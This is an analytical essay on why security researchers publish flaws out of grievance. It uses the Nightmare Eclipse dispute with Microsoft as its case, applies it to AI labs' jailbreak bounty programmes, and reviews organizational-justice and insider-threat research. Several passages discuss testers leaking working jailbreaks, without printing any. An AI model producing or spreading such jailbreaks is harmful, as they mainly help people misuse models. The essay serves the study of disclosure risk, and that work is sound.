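Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty programme and now runs Luta Security, thinks publishing a flaw is better than keeping quiet about it, and that vendors' threats push researchers towards silence. In CyberScoop's *Nightmare Eclipse incident shows the researcher-vendor fights may never fully go away*, she says researchers may report, withhold, sell or publish a flaw, as long as they don't use it to extort or attack people. She considers even a threat to publish on a set date lawful, however ugly it sounds. She thought Microsoft should have said nothing publicly.

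Moussouris also said he had violated no duty, but that was months before he identified himself. Former employees often owe their employer confidentiality, although nobody has shown that he used confidential information. Windows Central argued that US free-speech law would protect the disclosures, while computer-misuse law might apply depending on how he obtained the exploits. He was living in Germany, so that protection may not help him much.

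Kevin Beaumont, another former Microsoft employee, was less sympathetic to the researcher. In *Microsoft's stance on zero day exploits is a dumpster fire* (2026), he says that the campaign felt weird at times and that the researcher seemed to think he was entitled to payment. But he mostly criticises Microsoft. He argues that GitHub has long hosted exploits for competitors' products, so removing only those for Microsoft's products looked self-serving. He also points out that it is difficult to report flaws responsibly after the vendor has disabled your reporting account, which makes Microsoft's open invitation less convincing.

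Others blamed both sides. Andrew Morris, who founded the security company GreyNoise, called the researcher "extremely petty" but said that threatening legal action has never worked. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems thought the damage from Microsoft's response went well beyond one researcher. Microsoft had a reasonable complaint, but it lost the support of people who also disliked the releases by adding a reference to criminal cases.

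### Testing the grievance explanation

The Microsoft releases meet all three conditions for a grievance-driven release. Naceri had worked for the company and reported flaws to it. He was already in a legal dispute with it when he published BlueHammer, so he did not invent the dispute later to justify the releases. Other obvious motives don't explain the releases well.

Money is the weakest explanation for the releases. Working Windows exploits are valuable, and he wrote that "no amount of money will stand between me and my determination against Microsoft". He may have had no buyer and been boasting, but giving an exploit away destroys most of its resale value, and he did so repeatedly. He released the exploits just after Microsoft's updates, which suggests that he wanted to cause the company as much trouble as possible.

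He also did not publish everything he found. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and reports them to vendors, had credited him since 2020. Born quotes a reader who noted that Google and Kaspersky had paid the researcher for reports, and that he topped a Kaspersky list of credited researchers on 15 April, two weeks after BlueHammer. It seems he could work with vendors and had made an exception for Microsoft.

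However, he had made the same exception in November 2021, when he published a Windows exploit and told the news site BleepingComputer that he was frustrated by Microsoft's shrinking bounties. This casts some doubt on his statement in September 2026 that "it was never about the bounties". It also suggests that, even before he lost his job, he was more willing than most researchers to publish in anger.

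The delay is also hard to explain. Microsoft told him to leave in September 2024, and BlueHammer appeared about eighteen months later. The dismissal may have been the underlying cause and a rejected report the trigger, or the lawsuit may have been going badly. He never said publicly which agreement someone had broken.

The September exploits for other vendors' products are the hardest to explain as a response to unfair treatment. He has made no known complaint about Avast, CrowdStrike or Nvidia, and WinFuture says he also targeted Kaspersky, which had rewarded him. He described his campaign as a protest on behalf of people Microsoft had laid off, but that doesn't explain why he published a flaw in an Nvidia product. He had been looking for work without success, so he may have wanted to show what he could do. By then he also had a large audience. The available evidence doesn't support counting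 these releases as grievance-driven, although they might never have happened without the quarrel that made him famous.

His past employment changes what we can learn from the case. Barracuda's *Nightmare-Eclipse* (2026) had already suggested in May that he might be a former insider, because he knew Windows so well. If the dismissal was the main cause, faster replies to bug reports or larger bounties would probably not have prevented the releases, but help with his residence permit might have. Naceri says he asked only to be allowed to stay in Germany.

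Ammar Askar is closer to the ordinary disappointed tester. In early June he said that his last dealings with Microsoft's security team had been so poor that he would publish any flaw he found in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. He then released one, with working exploit code that attackers could use to steal GitHub login tokens. According to CyberScoop, his complaint was entirely about how Microsoft had treated him as a researcher, which a company can fix.

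Plenty of people with similar complaints have not released exploits. The Record lists several, including Haifei Li of the security firm Check Point, who publicly criticised Microsoft and said it had patched a flaw he reported but hadn't told him. Netzwoche's *Microsofts Bug-Bounty-Programm verzeichnet Rekordjahr* (2026) reports that Microsoft paid bounties to 562 researchers in a record year. The two people who published in anger are a very small minority by comparison, although the total leaves out those whose reports earned nothing, who are the most likely to be angry.

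### SandboxEscaper

Microsoft had faced something similar in 2018 and 2019, when a researcher known as SandboxEscaper published several Windows exploits without waiting for fixes. Microsoft later hired her, and Beaumont says she did good work there. He mentions her because the company had hired her for doing what it now seemed to call criminal. She has said that she is not Nightmare Eclipse, and Beaumont doesn't link the two.

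Microsoft had already given Nightmare Eclipse a job. Going by the dates in Burnel, he joined the company in about 2022, after his angry release of 2021. Of these two people, one apparently settled in well, but Nightmare Eclipse lost his job and became a much bigger problem than before. Hiring someone gives them a salary and a reason to cooperate, but also more to lose if the relationship fails. A company that regularly hired people after such releases would also encourage others to make them.

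### What carries over to AI labs

A skilled person can keep finding flaws after a company cuts them off. Even after his accounts were closed, Naceri published both ShieldBreak and SignDrop on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. He released six exploits in April and May and four from June to August, so the tougher response may have slowed him down, or he may have had fewer left. A lab that bans a good jailbreaker would face the same problem, since the jailbreaker can open another account or test another company's model.

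Incomplete fixes made things worse for Microsoft. ShieldBreak got around the patch for RoguePlanet, and ShieldCrash got around the patch for ShieldBreak. MiniPlasma revived a flaw that Microsoft had first fixed in 2020. Labs should expect the same, because an angry tester has a good reason to look for gaps in a fix.

A lab can fix a jailbreak faster than Microsoft can fix a Windows flaw, because the lab only has to patch its own servers, while Microsoft has to get each update onto customers' computers. A disgruntled tester would therefore usually do less damage with a jailbreak than Naceri did with a Windows exploit, unless the model is open-weight.

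Moussouris's defence of publication is also weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks. When someone publishes a Windows flaw, customers can limit what untrusted programs may do and watch for signs of an attack while they wait for the patch. The public has no comparable defence against a prompt that produces instructions for a chemical weapon. Disclosing that a model is vulnerable may put useful pressure on the lab, but publishing the working prompt mainly helps people who want to misuse it.

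Few external testers have as much at stake in one company as Naceri, who stood to lose his career and his right to stay in the country. A bounty hunter whose claim is rejected has usually lost some time and money. The closest match at an AI lab would be a former employee or a long-term contractor. Naceri says his Microsoft account still worked for about two months after the company put him on leave, and that he could reach internal resources with it. If a lab failed to cut off someone with access to a model without safeguards, that person could take far more than a jailbreak.

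## What research on unfair treatment predicts

The Sora leak and the Windows exploits suggest that a grievance can lead someone to publish. They can't show how much it raises the odds, because nobody counted the people who had similar grievances and published nothing. In a field called organizational justice, psychologists have studied for decades what employees do when they think an employer has treated them unfairly. Their results suggest that people who feel wronged are somewhat more likely to harm the organisation, usually in small ways, and that many leave. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary employees, so it may not apply as well to people who find jailbreaks.

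### Four kinds of unfairness

Researchers in this field study perceptions, so they count a decision as unfair if most people see it as unfair, even if it is fair by some philosophical standard. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes four kinds of justice, and a bounty programme can fail at any of them.

- Distributive justice is fairness in what people receive. A hunter earns $500 for a jailbreak and then learns that someone else earned $5,000 for a very similar one.
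- Procedural justice is fairness in how an organisation reaches its decisions. The lab grades a jailbreak under a rule it adopted after the hunter submitted it, and allows no appeal.
- Interpersonal justice is politeness and respect. An employee handling the report tells the hunter to stop wasting the team's time.
- Informational justice is honest and adequate explanation. The lab closes the report with a form email that gives no reason.

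Some researchers measure interpersonal and informational justice together and call the result interactional justice.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that a fair procedure is consistent, unbiased, based on accurate information, open to correction, ethical, and attentive to the views of everyone it affects. Bounty programmes have a problem with bias, because the company that would have to pay also decides whether the finding counts. But earlier research on legal disputes found that people were willing to let somebody else make the decision as long as they had a proper chance to present their case. Colquitt and colleagues call this one of the most replicated findings in the field.

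For rewards, the classic theory is John Stacey Adams's equity theory of 1965. Adams argued that people care less about the amount they receive than about how it compares with what they put in, and with what somebody else got for their own contribution. A person feels underpaid when

own rewards ÷ own contributions < the other person's rewards ÷ the other person's contributions.

Suppose two hunters each earn $1,000 for a jailbreak, but one spent 50 hours on it and the other spent five, so they earned $20 and $200 an hour. The slower hunter may feel cheated, while the lab sees two equally useful reports and can't understand the complaint. Hunters disagree about what should determine payment. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 of them for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*. Nine argued that payment should depend on how serious the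 flaw is, and seven that it should be proportional to effort.

The comparison is also entirely subjective, as Adams acknowledged. Hunters can compare their pay with another hunter's, with a lab engineer's salary, or with the lab's own valuation, as the Sora artists did, so no payment will look fair by every comparison.

### Theft after a pay cut

Equity theory predicts that people who feel underpaid will try to restore the balance, perhaps by taking something. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, tested this at three factories owned by the same company in the American Midwest. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the factories to avoid layoffs. Pay at the third stayed the same.

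Greenberg chose at random which of the two affected factories would get a careful explanation. At that factory, the company president held a meeting of about 90 minutes, showed charts of the company's finances, expressed regret, promised that everyone in the plant would take the same cut, and spent about an hour answering questions. At the other factory, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts, did not apologise, and offered to take one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

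To measure theft, headquarters staff who did not know what Greenberg was testing worked out each week how much inventory was missing for no known reason, such as waste or sales. They did this for ten weeks before the pay cut, ten weeks during it and ten weeks after.

Before the pay cut, the three factories had similar rates of theft. During it, the rate was 8.9% at the factory given a poor explanation, 5.7% at the one given a good explanation and 3.7% at the one where pay had not changed. After normal pay returned, the rates were similar again. At the factory given the poor explanation, 12 of the remaining 52 workers also quit during the ten weeks, compared with one person at the other two factories combined.

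This is unusually good evidence, since Greenberg measured real losses and the pay cut clearly came before the rise in theft. The careful explanation cost the company almost nothing. But with only one factory in each condition, any other difference between the factories could have affected the result. The two meetings also differed in several ways, so we can't tell whether the charts, the apology or the president's presence helped most.

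Workers who heard the good explanation did not rate their pay as significantly less fair during the cut, yet theft at their factory still rose, which complicates the usual reading of Greenberg's study. Some of them may just have needed the money, and Greenberg couldn't tell whether workers stole out of resentment or to make up what they had lost. A tester who posts a jailbreak for free doesn't recover any missing pay, so Greenberg's result applies to such leaks only to the extent that the workers stole from resentment. If they were replacing lost wages, the closer parallel is a tester who sells a jailbreak after the lab refuses to pay for it.

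Greenberg later ran an experiment with students doing a paid task, which is closer to a bounty than a factory job is. Students who got only a curt explanation of the pay rate were more likely to take extra money than those who got a full explanation, according to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*.

### When unfair pay leads to retaliation

Greenberg varied the explanation but not the company's procedures. Skarlicki and Folger (1997), in *Retaliation in the Workplace*, studied how different kinds of unfairness combine. They gave questionnaires to 240 workers at a factory in the south central United States and got 167 usable responses. The workers rated how fair their pay and the company's procedures were, and how well their supervisor treated and informed them.

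People rarely admit to sabotage, so for each worker, Skarlicki and Folger asked a randomly chosen colleague on the same shift how often that worker had done any of 17 things in the past month. Other workers at the factory had drawn up the list from incidents they had seen and regarded as getting even. It included deliberately damaging equipment and taking supplies home, but also gossiping about the boss and taking a long lunch. The average score was 1.53 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (six or more times), so even these mostly minor acts were fairly rare.

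Workers who saw more unfairness retaliated more. The correlations between fairness and retaliation were −0.44 for pay, −0.53 for procedures and −0.54 for treatment by the supervisor (0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one). But unfair pay significantly predicted retaliation only among workers who gave low ratings to both the procedures and the supervisor. Skarlicki and Folger think a considerate supervisor can partly make up for unfair procedures, and vice versa.

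This would be encouraging for labs, which can't pay every hunter what the hunter thinks a finding is worth. A low payment would be most likely to provoke retaliation when the lab also offers no appeal and no explanation. However, the three-way combination accounted for only an extra 3% of the variation in retaliation, and the result comes from a single factory.

*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants with a theft problem, gives the idea some support. Perceptions of procedural justice helped predict how much theft employees had observed, but perceptions of fair pay did not. Employees' views on whether theft was wrong also mattered. This is worrying for labs because many security researchers consider full disclosure respectable. A tester who would never steal a laptop from a lab might feel no guilt about publishing a jailbreak.

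### How strong the link is

Two large reviews give these studies context. The 2001 review by Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies and included a category of "negative reactions" such as theft and retaliation. *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) drew on 493 separate samples and examined counterproductive work behaviour, a broader category that also covers behaviour such as lateness, poor attendance and verbal abuse.

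| Kind of justice | Correlation with negative reactions, 2001 | Correlation with counterproductive behaviour, 2013 | Variation accounted for, 2013 | Samples behind the 2013 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | −0.26 | −0.22 | 5% | 24 |
| Procedural | −0.27 | −0.23 | 5% | 30 |
| Interpersonal | −0.30 | −0.20 | 4% | 10 |
| Informational | −0.29 | −0.23 | 5% | 9 |

A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the differences between people in how badly they behave (0.3 squared is 0.09). The other 91% reflects other factors, such as personality, opportunity or measurement error. Correcting for unreliable questionnaires strengthens the 2013 correlations slightly, to between −0.24 and −0.29.

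Suppose a company splits its 200 employees into two equal groups by how fairly they feel it treats them. With a correlation of 0.3, and assuming that both fairness and misbehaviour follow a bell curve, about 60 of the 100 who feel less fairly treated will be in the worse-behaved half of the workforce, compared with about 40 of the other 100. That difference is large enough for an employer to care about, but how fairly people feel treated would be a terrible way to pick out individual troublemakers.

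The four kinds of justice have almost the same correlations, so a lab can't use the reviews to decide which one to fix first. People who see one kind of unfairness also tend to see the others, which makes the four kinds hard to separate.

Unfairness predicts some milder reactions better than it predicts theft and retaliation. In the 2001 review, distributive justice had a correlation of −0.41 with withdrawal (including absence, neglect and quitting), compared with −0.26 for theft and retaliation. The correlation between procedural justice and trust was 0.52. Employees who feel wronged are apparently more likely to lose trust in the company than to steal or retaliate. Rude treatment was an exception, as interpersonal justice had almost no correlation with withdrawal.

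The correlations also vary a lot around these averages. For procedural justice, Colquitt and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the true correlation in most settings is between −0.09 and −0.47. The link is therefore close to zero in some settings and fairly strong in others, and the researchers mostly couldn't explain why. The correlation in AI red teaming could be anywhere in that range.

People's emotions explained part of the link between misbehaviour and unfair outcomes, unfair procedures and disrespect. Reduced trust and commitment did not seem to explain it. Misbehaviour may therefore be more hot-headed than calculating. If so, a lab shouldn't be too reassured that its relationship with a bounty hunter is brief, because people can get angry at a company they have dealt with once.

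### Whether unfairness is the cause

Much of this research surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether the sense of unfairness or the bad behaviour came first. An employee who steals and then gets a warning may decide that the company is unfair. Someone who already wants to leak a jailbreak has a reason to remember every slow reply. In both cases the correlation would look the same as if unfairness had caused the bad behaviour.

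Personality could also explain why people who see more unfairness behave worse, since people prone to anger and distress, a trait psychologists call negative affectivity, may do both. *Personality as a moderator in the relationship between fairness and retaliation* (Skarlicki, Folger and Tesluk, 1999) followed up the factory study by testing whether this trait and agreeableness help to explain who retaliates. *The moderating effect of power distance on the relationship between organizational justice* (Colon Basora) surveyed people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The expected correlations appeared at first but were no longer significant after adjusting for negative affectivity and for people's wish to make a good impression. This is only one online survey, but it is a good reason to treat the averages in the two large reviews as upper estimates of what unfairness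 causes.

Experiments can establish whether unfair treatment comes before retaliation, although researchers can hardly provoke real sabotage to study it. *The Role of Self-Esteem and Social Influences in Aggressive Reactions* (Burton, Mitchell and Lee, 2005) found in one of two experiments that poor personal treatment can lead people to intend to retaliate. Intending to retaliate is much easier than doing it, particularly in an experiment where nobody will lose a job.

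The research on computer misuse has the same weakness. In *Beyond deterrence*, Willison and Warkentin complained that studies of employees who break security rules had concentrated on poor training and carelessness, and called for more work on deliberate abuse. *The Role of Perceptions of Organizational Injustice and Techniques of Neutralization* (Warkentin, Willison and Johnston, 2011) took up that question with a factorial survey, which asks people to respond to short scenarios whose details vary. It examined perceived injustice together with the threat of punishment and "neutralization", the excuses people use to feel better about breaking a rule. *Examining employee computer abuse intentions* (Willison, Warkentin and Johnston, 2017) applied the same ideas to unfair outcomes and procedures.

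Excuses probably matter for testers too. A tester who leaks a jailbreak can say that the public has a right to know, which is sometimes true and is a much better excuse than a thief usually has. But both studies measured what employees intended to do, so a lab can't use them to estimate how many people with a grievance would actually misuse their access.

### What security researchers report

Surveys of people who look for software flaws are much more relevant. In 2015, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought together companies, researchers and civil-society groups to discuss how people report flaws. A working group from these discussions surveyed 414 security researchers from 51 countries, about half of whom worked independently. The results appeared in NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* in 2016.

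About 92% of the researchers usually reported flaws through some form of coordinated disclosure, and only 4% usually went straight to the public. However, more than a quarter had published a flaw because a vendor missed a deadline, and another 20% had considered doing so. The working group concluded that researchers who went public had generally done so out of frustration, mostly over communication.

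When asked what they expected in return for reporting a flaw, 70% of respondents chose communication from the vendor, 53% chose credit and only 15% chose money. Nearly all (95%) expected the vendor to tell them when it had resolved the issue, but only 58% said that vendors did. Of those who expected a deadline, only 18% thought the vendor should stick to it regardless of the circumstances. These answers are consistent with Greenberg's result, since people seem to put up with a disappointing decision more easily when somebody explains it.

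The "more than a quarter" figure can't be read as the rate of grievance-driven releases, because the survey had no question about feeling wronged. A researcher who publishes after a missed deadline may simply be following a policy, as Mindgard was. The figure also doesn't measure the proportion of reports that ended in publication, because respondents chose the statements that best matched their usual experience. The group recruited through the press, social media and personal contacts, and admitted that its sample leaned towards people already familiar with disclosure. Researchers who dislike the whole system were probably less likely to respond.

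In 2019, Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bounty hunters to list what they liked and disliked about the work. They condensed the answers into 54 items, which 159 hunters then rated. Slow or missing replies were the biggest problem, followed by disappointing responses, such as a lower reward than expected or a downgraded severity rating.

They turned the ratings into scores for comparing problems in pairs. The probability that a hunter would rate one problem as bigger than another is the first problem's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Poor responsiveness scored 0.130 and restrictive disclosure rules, including NDAs, scored 0.041, so a hunter would rate poor responsiveness as the bigger problem about 76% of the time (0.130 ÷ 0.171). Against legal threats, which scored 0.028, the figure is about 82%. Legal threats probably ranked so low here, even though legal action worried 60% of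 the NTIA respondents, because many bounty programmes offer a safe harbor, which hunters rated as one of the main benefits of bounties.

The two surveys also differ on money, perhaps because they sampled different groups. Akgul and colleagues surveyed bounty hunters, who had chosen paid work and rated money as the greatest benefit of bounties, slightly ahead of learning. NTIA's group surveyed anyone who reports flaws, and few respondents expected payment. Labs deal with both groups. Someone who enters a jailbreak bounty probably expects fair payment, while a hobbyist who emails a lab may mainly want a reply.

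Akgul and colleagues also asked hunters why they leave programmes. The answers overlapped so much with the hunters' general complaints that the researchers merged the two lists. Bad communication therefore makes some hunters quit, but the surveys did not cover whether they also retaliated. Most of the 159 hunters probably came from a group with recent public bug reports, so people who had quit in disgust were less likely to take part. The surveys also predate most labs' jailbreak bounties. AI testers may differ from bug hunters, since those Inie and colleagues interviewed were motivated mainly by curiosity.

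### How far this applies to external testers

These studies mostly measured minor acts, such as long lunches and gossip, that are easy to repeat and fairly easy to deny, whereas publishing a jailbreak is a single serious act that may end a tester's career. Skarlicki and Folger combined 17 acts into one score partly because rare individual acts, such as sabotage, correlate only weakly with general attitudes. We should therefore expect feelings of unfairness to predict leaks less well than they predict retaliation in general.

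Many external testers can also leave more easily than employees can. An employee who needs the salary may stay and retaliate quietly. Most of the hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed spent less than 20 hours a week on bounties, so many could move to another programme without much loss. Being able to leave before a quarrel becomes serious should make retaliation less likely. Contractors and invited experts who depend on one lab are much more like employees in this respect.

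On the other hand, outsiders who want to retaliate have few minor ways to do it. They can complain, withhold their next finding or publish a jailbreak, but they can't work slowly or steal supplies as an employee could. Independent testers also have no job to lose, and publishing, unlike theft, may bring them followers or offers of work. It is hard to say whether this outweighs the ease of leaving, but it probably does for the few testers angry enough to act.

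Some invented numbers show what a modest effect would mean for a lab. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 testers feel wronged. A tester who feels fairly treated has a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a given year, and feeling wronged triples that to 0.3%. The lab should expect 0.6 leaks a year from the aggrieved testers and 0.8 from everyone else, or 1.4 in total. Treating everybody well enough to remove the grievances would reduce the total to 1.0. That would prevent more than a quarter of the leaks, which is worth the effort of sending prompt and honest emails. If the lab instead put the 200 aggrieved testers under suspicion, in a typical year it would be watching at least 199 people who were not going to leak anything, and giving them a new reason to feel wronged.

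## How insiders move from grievance to harm, and what differs for outsiders

Insider threat is harm done by someone who misuses access or knowledge an organisation gave them. Researchers who study it start with serious cases, which workplace surveys rarely capture, and trace what led to them. They have found that most saboteurs had a dispute at work before they attacked. This finding helps explain how a quarrel can escalate, but it doesn't show how likely a particular quarrel is to end in an attack.

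### Forty-nine cases of sabotage

Much of this research goes back to a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which current or former staff used computers to sabotage an American organisation or harm a particular person. They found the cases in news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's own files on computer fraud. They read investigators' and court records and interviewed people from 25 companies and 39 law-enforcement or prosecuting agencies, but only one attacker.

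In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer was angry about his shrinking role. He moved critical software onto a single server, bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes, and planted code that deleted the software after the company fired him. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. But about 60% of the organisations lost $20,000 or less.

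Before the attacks, 85% of the attackers had a grievance. In 92% of those cases it was about work, so roughly 78% of the attackers had a work grievance. A specific event or series of events set off 92% of the attacks, most commonly a dismissal (47%), a dispute with a current or former employer (20%), or a demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%.

The 84% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose their cases. They included only attacks aimed mainly at sabotage or personal harm, not those mainly about money or stealing information. Saboteurs are more likely than thieves to want revenge, so the figure would probably be lower across all insider attacks. Keeney and colleagues also warn that organisations often keep such incidents quiet, and that the known cases may not be representative.

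One attacker had reported a security flaw to his managers, who never fixed it. After he lost his job, he used it against the company. Any lab that leaves many jailbreak reports unanswered gives the outside testers who sent them the same opportunity.

### How a disappointment can turn into an attack

In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) looked for a common sequence of events in the 30 cases with enough detail. Their model begins with an employee who gets used to some freedom or reward, such as running the company's network however he likes. Each time the company allows it, he expects a little more. Then a new supervisor enforces the rules, or a bonus is smaller than usual, and the unmet expectation makes him disgruntled.

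The insider's disgruntlement shows in warning behaviour, such as arguments with colleagues or missed work. The company responds with a sanction, perhaps a reprimand or a cut in his system privileges. This may stop the behaviour, or it may disappoint and anger him further, leading to more warning behaviour and more sanctions. Meanwhile, he may be preparing an attack, for example by creating a secret account. The final trigger is often a demotion or dismissal.

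The part about sanctions matters most for labs, because it means the organisation's own response could help cause the attack. According to Moore and colleagues, whether a sanction calms people down or provokes them depends largely on their personality. A manager may have some idea how an employee will react, but a lab that has only exchanged a few emails with a bounty hunter probably doesn't.

The evidence for the model is weaker than its percentages suggest. All 30 attackers had unmet expectations and "personal predispositions" towards causing harm, and 97% had experienced stressful events. But these categories are very broad. The predispositions range from drug addiction to poor personal hygiene, and the stressful events include a divorce, a new supervisor and a death in the family. Most adults would eventually meet at least one of these descriptions. The predispositions are supposed to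 explain why one person attacks while colleagues in the same situation don't, but the researchers didn't study those colleagues.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generalise confidently from these cases. Their advice on prevention, such as setting clear expectations early, relies on expert opinion because the case files rarely showed whether a countermeasure had worked.

### The critical path

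A similar model covers spies and people who attacked their colleagues, as well as saboteurs. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the CIA's journal in 2015, describe four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. The person has a predisposition, such as a psychiatric problem, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, or contacts who might want to harm the organisation.
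2. Stressors add pressure. These can be personal, professional or financial.
3. The person starts behaving in ways that concern others, such as breaking security rules or quarrelling with colleagues.
4. The organisation responds badly. It may ignore the problem, or it may investigate or dismiss the person so harshly that the risk increases.

Very few employees have all four, and even those who do may never harm anyone, because a sensible response or a change in their circumstances can take them off the path. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. His account fits the model well, but he had just been caught and had an obvious reason to blame someone else.

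Suppose a bounty hunter called Maya was once suspended from a bounty platform for publishing a flaw too early. In the model, that history is a predisposition. Last year a lab paid her $3,000 for a jailbreak, so she expects about the same for her next one. She then loses her day job and spends three weeks on a new jailbreak, which the lab rejects as a duplicate without showing her any evidence. The job loss and the rejection are stressors. She sends four angry emails in a week and posts that the lab steals from researchers, which is concerning behaviour. Nobody replies for two weeks. Then the lab's lawyers remind her about her NDA and the lab closes her account, and she publishes the jailbreak that night.

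Her story could have gone differently at almost any point, for example if she had found another job or a friend had talked her out of it. If the lab had sent her the date and a redacted summary of the earlier report, she would probably have stayed annoyed but moved on. The lab saw only her emails and her public post. It didn't know about her finances or the suspension, so it couldn't have told her apart from the many hunters who are rude to a triage team but never leak anything.

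Shaw and Sellers accept that the ability to predict who will do harm is not well established. They recommend the model mainly for assessing people who have already come to an organisation's attention.

### Why case studies can't give the odds

Keeney and colleagues measured what share of attackers had a grievance. A lab wants to know what share of people with a grievance will attack, which is much smaller and can't be calculated from a set of cases in which everyone attacked.

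The 78% figure doesn't even show that grievances raise the risk unless we know how common they are among other employees. If 78% of ordinary employees also had a work grievance, there would be no link at all. For a very rough comparison, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, cite a survey in which about 55% of US federal employees were satisfied with their organisation, and they treat the other 45% as dissatisfied. If 45% of all employees had a work grievance, sabotage would be about four times as common among them as among everyone else:

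(78 ÷ 45) ÷ (22 ÷ 55) ≈ 4.3

The true ratio could be higher, because many people who aren't satisfied with their employer have no real grievance. It could also be lower, because investigators who already know that someone wiped a server will look much harder for a grievance than people running a staff survey would.

Even a fourfold increase may leave the risk very small. Suppose one employee in 10,000 commits sabotage in a given year. Under the same assumptions, the annual risk would be about 1 in 5,800 for an employee with a grievance and 1 in 25,000 for one without. Nobody knows the real rates. The 2016 study assumed in a computer simulation that 0.2% of disgruntled employees attack each year, but the researchers chose this figure because it seemed plausible, without measuring it.

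### Most warnings would be false

If few testers leak, a lab that watches for warning signs may mostly flag people who never would. Suppose a lab has 500 external testers, of whom five (1%) would leak something, and it treats hostile emails as a warning sign. Four of the five leakers (80%) send such emails, but so do about 50 of the other 495 testers (10%). The lab would flag about 54 testers, of whom only four (roughly 7%) would leak, and it would miss one leaker.

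The 80% is fairly realistic, since that is the share of saboteurs in the 2005 study who had drawn attention through worrying or inappropriate behaviour. The 10% is probably too low. Such behaviour included lateness and poor performance, which are common in any workplace, and bounty hunters often have reason to complain. The result depends heavily on these numbers:

| Testers who would leak | Other testers who show the sign | Testers flagged | Leakers among them | Chance that a flagged tester would leak |
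|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| 1% | 40% | 202 | 4 | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 51 | 0.8 on average | 2% |

In the original example, a flagged tester is about seven times as likely to leak as the average tester, but 13 out of 14 flagged testers would not leak. The flag is therefore a good reason to read the person's complaint today instead of next month, but not to treat them as a suspect.

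Waiting for a clearer sign, such as a direct threat, would mean missing most of the leakers. Only 20% of the saboteurs made a direct threat beforehand. They made those threats to people other than the target, and just one also threatened the target.

### Threatening punishment

One way to prevent leaks is to make people fear punishment. Deterrence theory assumes that people weigh how likely and how severe a punishment would be. According to *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020), security researchers have used the theory widely, with mixed results. Willison and colleagues describe a study of five large organisations in China in which deterrence had no significant effect on whether employees intended to break security rules. In another study they cite, sanctions weakened the link between stress and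 personal internet use at work.

In an experiment with written scenarios, Willison and colleagues found that unfair procedures could lead employees to intend to misuse computers, and that the certainty of punishment affected this link. They had also expected unfair rewards and the severity of punishment to matter, but neither appears among their main findings. If the same holds for testers, a modest penalty that a lab applies consistently would work better than a harsh NDA clause that nobody expects the lab to enforce.

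In the 2005 study, 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences for themselves might be, although 90% faced criminal charges. This can't show that deterrence fails, because the study leaves out anyone who thought about prison and decided against an attack.

Excuses, or neutralization, may be one reason why deterrence sometimes fails. Vance and colleagues list five classic ones, first described by the criminologists Sykes and Matza in 1957. To measure some of them, Siponen and Vance (2010) asked whether it was acceptable to break a security policy if, for example, the company hadn't advertised it or nobody got hurt. An angry tester could use all five:

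- Denying responsibility: the lab's rules were so vague that nobody could have followed them.
- Denying the injury: the lab will patch the jailbreak by tomorrow, so publishing it won't hurt anyone.
- Denying the victim: the lab refused to pay and deserves what it gets.
- Condemning the critics: the lab trained its model on other people's work without asking, so it can't lecture anyone about rules.
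- Appealing to a higher loyalty: the public needs to know that the model is unsafe.

A lab can weaken the first excuse by writing clearer rules, and the third by paying what it promised. More threats won't weaken any of the excuses, and a lawyer's letter to someone with a reasonable complaint may strengthen the fourth.

### Making people feel supported

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT, have proposed relying less on punishment and more on positive incentives. They focus on perceived organisational support, which is how far people believe an organisation values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

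The 2016 study tested this idea in two ways. The researchers first rated three disgruntled insiders on a scale from −2 to +2. All three had negative scores for perceived support, two for engagement in their job, and only one for relations with colleagues. Two had stayed on fairly good terms with colleagues while betraying their organisation, so friendliness at work isn't a reliable sign that someone is harmless.

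They then surveyed people who worked on insider threat or knew about the cases in their organisation. The 23 respondents rated how supported and how fairly treated employees felt, and estimated how often employees misused computers for theft or sabotage. On five-point scales, a support rating one point higher went with a misbehaviour rating about one point lower (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). For fairness, the slope was −0.35 (−0.78 to −0.12).

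This is weak evidence. The same person provided both ratings for each organisation, so someone who liked their employer could have rated everything favourably. The respondents were guessing how other people felt, and only 22% answered every question, so the researchers had to estimate the missing answers. The confidence intervals also overlap, so the survey can't show that support matters more than fairness. The researchers say they can't generalise from the result and haven't shown that support reduces misbehaviour.

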